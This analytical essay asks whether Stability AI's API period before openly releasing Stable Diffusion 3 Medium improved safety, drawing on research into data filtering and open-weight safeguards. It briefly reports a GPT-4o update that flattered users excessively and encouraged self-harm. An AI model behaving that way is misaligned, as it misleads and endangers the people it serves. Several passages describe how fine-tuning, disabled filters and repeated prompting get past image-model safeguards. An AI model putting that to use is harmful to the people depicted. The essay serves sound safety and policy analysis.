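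## Whether an API period can make an open release safer

In February 2024 Stability AI called its preview of Stable Diffusion 3 "crucial for gathering insights" on performance and safety before an open release. It did not explain how those insights would make the release safer. For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

1. People who use a model through an API bring out faults and misuse that private testing misses.
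2. The developer can build what it learns into the weights, or into its decision whether to publish them.
3. The model it publishes is the model that people used.
4. Safeguards in the weights keep working after other people modify them.

A hosted service benefits from the first two alone, but an open release needs all four unless the developer learns something worrying enough to withhold the weights.

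Researchers call this step-by-step approach staged release. OpenAI made it well known in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that findings from the smaller models would guide what it did with the larger ones. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious users and study possible harms, which takes weeks at least and sometimes years. Stability AI's 56-day API period was at the short end of that range. The company had tried the same approach with the first Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

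A later paper, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), recommends offering a model through an API first, then releasing the weights if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. A developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing a paper, then opening an API, then releasing the weights, which is the order Stability AI had followed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for "concrete, testable safety criteria" for release. Stability AI published no such criteria for Stable Diffusion 3, so outsiders could not tell what finding, if any, would have stopped the release.

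### What users find that testers miss

SD3 Medium is good evidence for premise 1, although that evidence came after the release. Within hours, users saw that the model could not reliably draw people, a flaw Stability AI's testers had missed. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024), published the day after the release, quotes a user who got "one decent image out of 20 generations". 404 Media described mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and a woman lying on grass became the standard example of the flaw. Other users found that the model rendered text well.

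Users could notice this fault without the weights, so a few days of ordinary use through an API would almost certainly have exposed it. But Stability AI opened API access to SD3 Medium on the same day it published the weights.

Misuse is harder to observe. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model several times on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. With 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whatever the training data. With 9,000 prompts chosen to draw out unsafe pictures, the rate was 18.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images and 29.2% for the one trained on the most. A company would therefore learn very little about this risk by watching ordinary customers make advertisements and book covers. People who intend abuse also have little reason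 to try it through a paid account if the company has promised to release the weights "soon".

Some people make abusive images through hosted services when the services let them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2025 users of Grok, xAI's hosted system, used its image editor to make sexual pictures of real people, at up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Hosting did not prevent the abuse, but xAI could still change the service.

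*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights.

### Why SD3 Medium drew bodies badly

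Justin Maier of Civitai agreed with the users who blamed the filtering of explicit images. He wrote that the filter was meant to protect Stability AI from liability rather than to keep users safe. When discussing SDXL in December 2023, he had already argued that a model that has not learned some parts of the body will draw others, such as fingers, worse.

Kamachee and colleagues, however, think Stability AI had gone back to training on adult images with SDXL, judging from how many people used that model to make such images. If so, Maier's earlier diagnosis was wrong. Both inferred the training data from the model's behaviour or its popularity.

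404 Media's reporter wrote of the filtering theory, "I don't know if that's the case", and got no answer from the company. In July, Stability AI attributed the problems mainly to body poses and words "too rarely seen in the training set", but it did not explain why they were rare, so the dispute remains unsettled. A filter may have wrongly removed harmless pictures of people lying down, or the collection may never have had many.

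Later experiments have had mixed results on whether filtering training data harms a model's ability to draw other subjects. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, removed pictures of children from training data and found that the resulting models also had trouble with related subjects, such as playgrounds. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from removing unsafe images, but these made up only 1.2% of their original collection, and the researchers used general quality scores that do not check anatomy.

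The theory that filtering the training data caused the malformed bodies is plausible but unproven. To test it, someone would have to train SD3 Medium with and without the filter and compare how often each version generates malformed bodies.

### A different model on the API

OpenAI had moved from small models to large ones. Stability AI did the reverse, so premise 3 was false.

The larger model might have revealed the fault anyway. If a gap in the training data caused it, and both models were trained on the same data, the larger one probably had some trouble with the same poses. But its bad pictures may have been rare enough for customers to overlook. Stability AI does not seem to have published a comparison of the two models on such prompts.

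Stability AI could also have used the API period to test SD3 Medium, by running a sample of the eight weeks of real requests through it before publishing it. Some of those customers surely asked for images of people lying down. The company did not mention such a check in its account of its "initial testing."

The change of model may matter less for misuse. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled their model from 1.2 to 3.6 billion parameters, the share of unsafe pictures fell only from 16.6% to 16.3% with filtered data, and from 20.6% to 19.7% without filtering. What a developer learns about misuse of a large model might therefore apply to a smaller one, if both had the same training data and the same later adjustments. Stability AI has not confirmed either condition for its April and June models.

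### Which lessons travel with the weights

A developer can tighten its filters or close a customer's account within a day, but neither step changes the weights. Casper and colleagues consider add-on filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights. Kamachee and colleagues make the same point about the first Stable Diffusion, which came with a filter for sexual images.

| Safeguard | While the model is on an API | After users download the weights |
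|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Limits what the model readily produces | Still acts, but further training can weaken or undo it |
| Prompt filter | Stops forbidden requests | Acts only if the user keeps it |
| Output filter | Stops forbidden pictures before delivery | Acts only if the user keeps it |
| Account suspension | Cuts the customer off | Has no effect on downloaded copies |
| Licence terms | Bind the customer, whose use the provider can check | Still bind the user, but the developer rarely sees a breach |

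The safeguards that a developer can most easily improve during an API period no longer work once people download the weights. Little reported misuse during that period is also weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, because the API's filters may have prevented the misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers of the most capable models should set stricter limits before an open release than before a hosted one.

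More durable changes take longer, and eight weeks leaves little time for them. A developer that finds its data filter too weak may have to train the model again from the start. Replacing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, may also require retraining, because a developer has to choose the encoder before the main training begins. Friedrich and colleagues cut unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6% by using an encoder trained for safety.

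A quicker method is to adjust the finished weights so that the model no longer produces certain things. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports a small test of such an edit on an older Stable Diffusion model. The edit reduced unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, but later fine-tuning partly reversed this. Kamachee and colleagues consider most methods of this kind brittle, though they cite a newer one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training meant to undo it.

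In one clear case in this series, user feedback changed the weights. Stability AI wrote that it had developed Stable Diffusion 3.5 after listening to complaints about SD3 Medium. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) noted that the company even announced the new model with a picture of a woman lying on grass. Premise 2 can therefore hold for quality, but the company credited feedback on the open release, not the API.

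### How long data filtering lasts

Data filtering is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is downloaded, and Stability AI's models provide a rough natural experiment. The company used a strict filter on adult images for its 2.x models but not for its 1.x models. Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned versions on Civitai that carried an adult-content tag and found 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 19,015 for SDXL and only 186 for 2.x.

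Much of that 200-fold difference reflects the unpopularity of 2.x for every purpose. For every 100 ordinary versions, there were 49 adult ones with 1.x, 69 with SDXL and 20 with 2.x. Relative to ordinary use, adult use was therefore two to four times lower with the filtered model. The filter probably also contributed to the model's unpopularity, since people who wanted adult images could stay with 1.x. The researchers still think such obstacles are worthwhile because many people won't bother to get around them.

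The controlled experiments are less encouraging. Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four automatic judges flagged as unsafe, yet 13.6% of the resulting model's pictures were unsafe in a test made up mostly of hostile prompts. The model could apparently combine harmless things it had learned into something harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned their models on attractive pictures that all four judges had rated safe. The share of unsafe pictures from the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, so people who modify a model can weaken its safeguards without meaning to. Filtering still helped after fine-tuning, but the gap in unsafe rates between the models with the least and the most unsafe training data narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

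Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing children from a model's training data could prevent deliberate misuse. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a picture of a child wearing glasses in place of abuse images. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions undetected in a collection of billions of images. After this filtering, users needed at most 12 prompts to get the picture with high probability.

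The number of attempts matters because of a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a filter cuts r, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 50% to 5%, someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 59 attempts instead of 5. On an API, the provider has 59 opportunities to notice and close the account, while on a home computer the extra attempts only take more time.

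Further training removed most of the remaining protection, and Creţu and colleagues showed that it could restore a missing concept even after perfect filtering. They concluded that current methods of filtering out children give "no protection to open-weight models". Stability AI's filter targeted explicit images instead, and Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering reduced nudity and sexual content more than any other category. SD3 Medium's filter might therefore give somewhat more protection, but nobody has published a test of this.

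Results from language models suggest that the effect of filtering training data lasts longer for some subjects than for others. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats made it harder to teach models the subject later. Filtering toxic language has not had the same lasting effect. A specialised science is hard to relearn from a few examples, but a person's appearance is much easier, so filtering the training data of image models is probably more like filtering toxic language.

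Many modified image models are in circulation. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, nearly all made to depict real people, with almost 15 million downloads in total. They also looked more closely at popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a rival model family that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Across two sites, they found 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96% of which depicted women. The counts exclude privately shared models and do not measure how many images people made.

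Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Kamachee and colleagues report that users soon copied more than 5,000 of these models to another site.

### What a delay can still do

Premise 4 is the weakest of the four, at least for image models. But a developer doesn't need that premise if the API period persuades it not to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, so waiting keeps both options open. This is the best argument for an API period, but it applies only if the developer is prepared to withhold the weights, and Stability AI promised them in the same announcement that opened the API. It did eventually withhold the weights of the April models, but apparently for commercial reasons.

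A delay also gives outsiders time to test the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, suggests special access for auditors and red-teamers at each stage. If the weights will be open, they need to test the model after fine-tuning as well as in its original form. A developer can allow this under supervision by offering fine-tuning through its API. Stability AI announced no such service in April. Kamachee and colleagues also found no mention of staged deployment or of safety tests after fine-tuning in the technical reports for ten popular open video models.

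Child-safety groups could also use the API period, for instance to prepare detection tools and warn schools and the police. OpenAI studied the automatic detection of GPT-2's text during its staged release. But groups outside the company would need early access and a release date, and in April Stability AI told the public only that the weights would be available "soon".

The case against waiting is that an API prevents the scrutiny that would find many problems. Solaiman notes that hosted access limits outside research, and some methods require the weights. Tse and colleagues add that independent researchers can use open weights to check a developer's claims against a model's behaviour. This point is especially strong against Stability AI, which described its safeguards vaguely. But the need for scrutiny is a better argument for opening a model eventually, or for giving researchers early access,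 than for skipping the API period, because researchers can wait eight weeks and a release can't be undone.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, seven weeks after SD3 Medium came out. The report describes staged release as a way to let risks at one stage "become apparent before increasing access". The agency also warned that evidence of a danger might arrive only after a model's release. It asked how much risk a new open model adds beyond that from models already available. By that standard, SD3 Medium added little obvious risk, since people could already modify SDXL.

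The agency recommended monitoring instead of restrictions. FedScoop reported that the agency had too little evidence to conclude either that limits on open weights were justified or that they never would be. Its analysis covered only models with at least 10 billion parameters, which excluded even SD3 (8B), but it acknowledged that size may be a poor guide to what an image model can do.

Stability AI had told NTIA that open models would match the best closed ones "in due course", according to a comment quoted in the agency's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It put the recent gap for language models at eight to ten months. If that is right, one company's delay provides only limited time, and how useful the delay is depends on what the company and others do during it.
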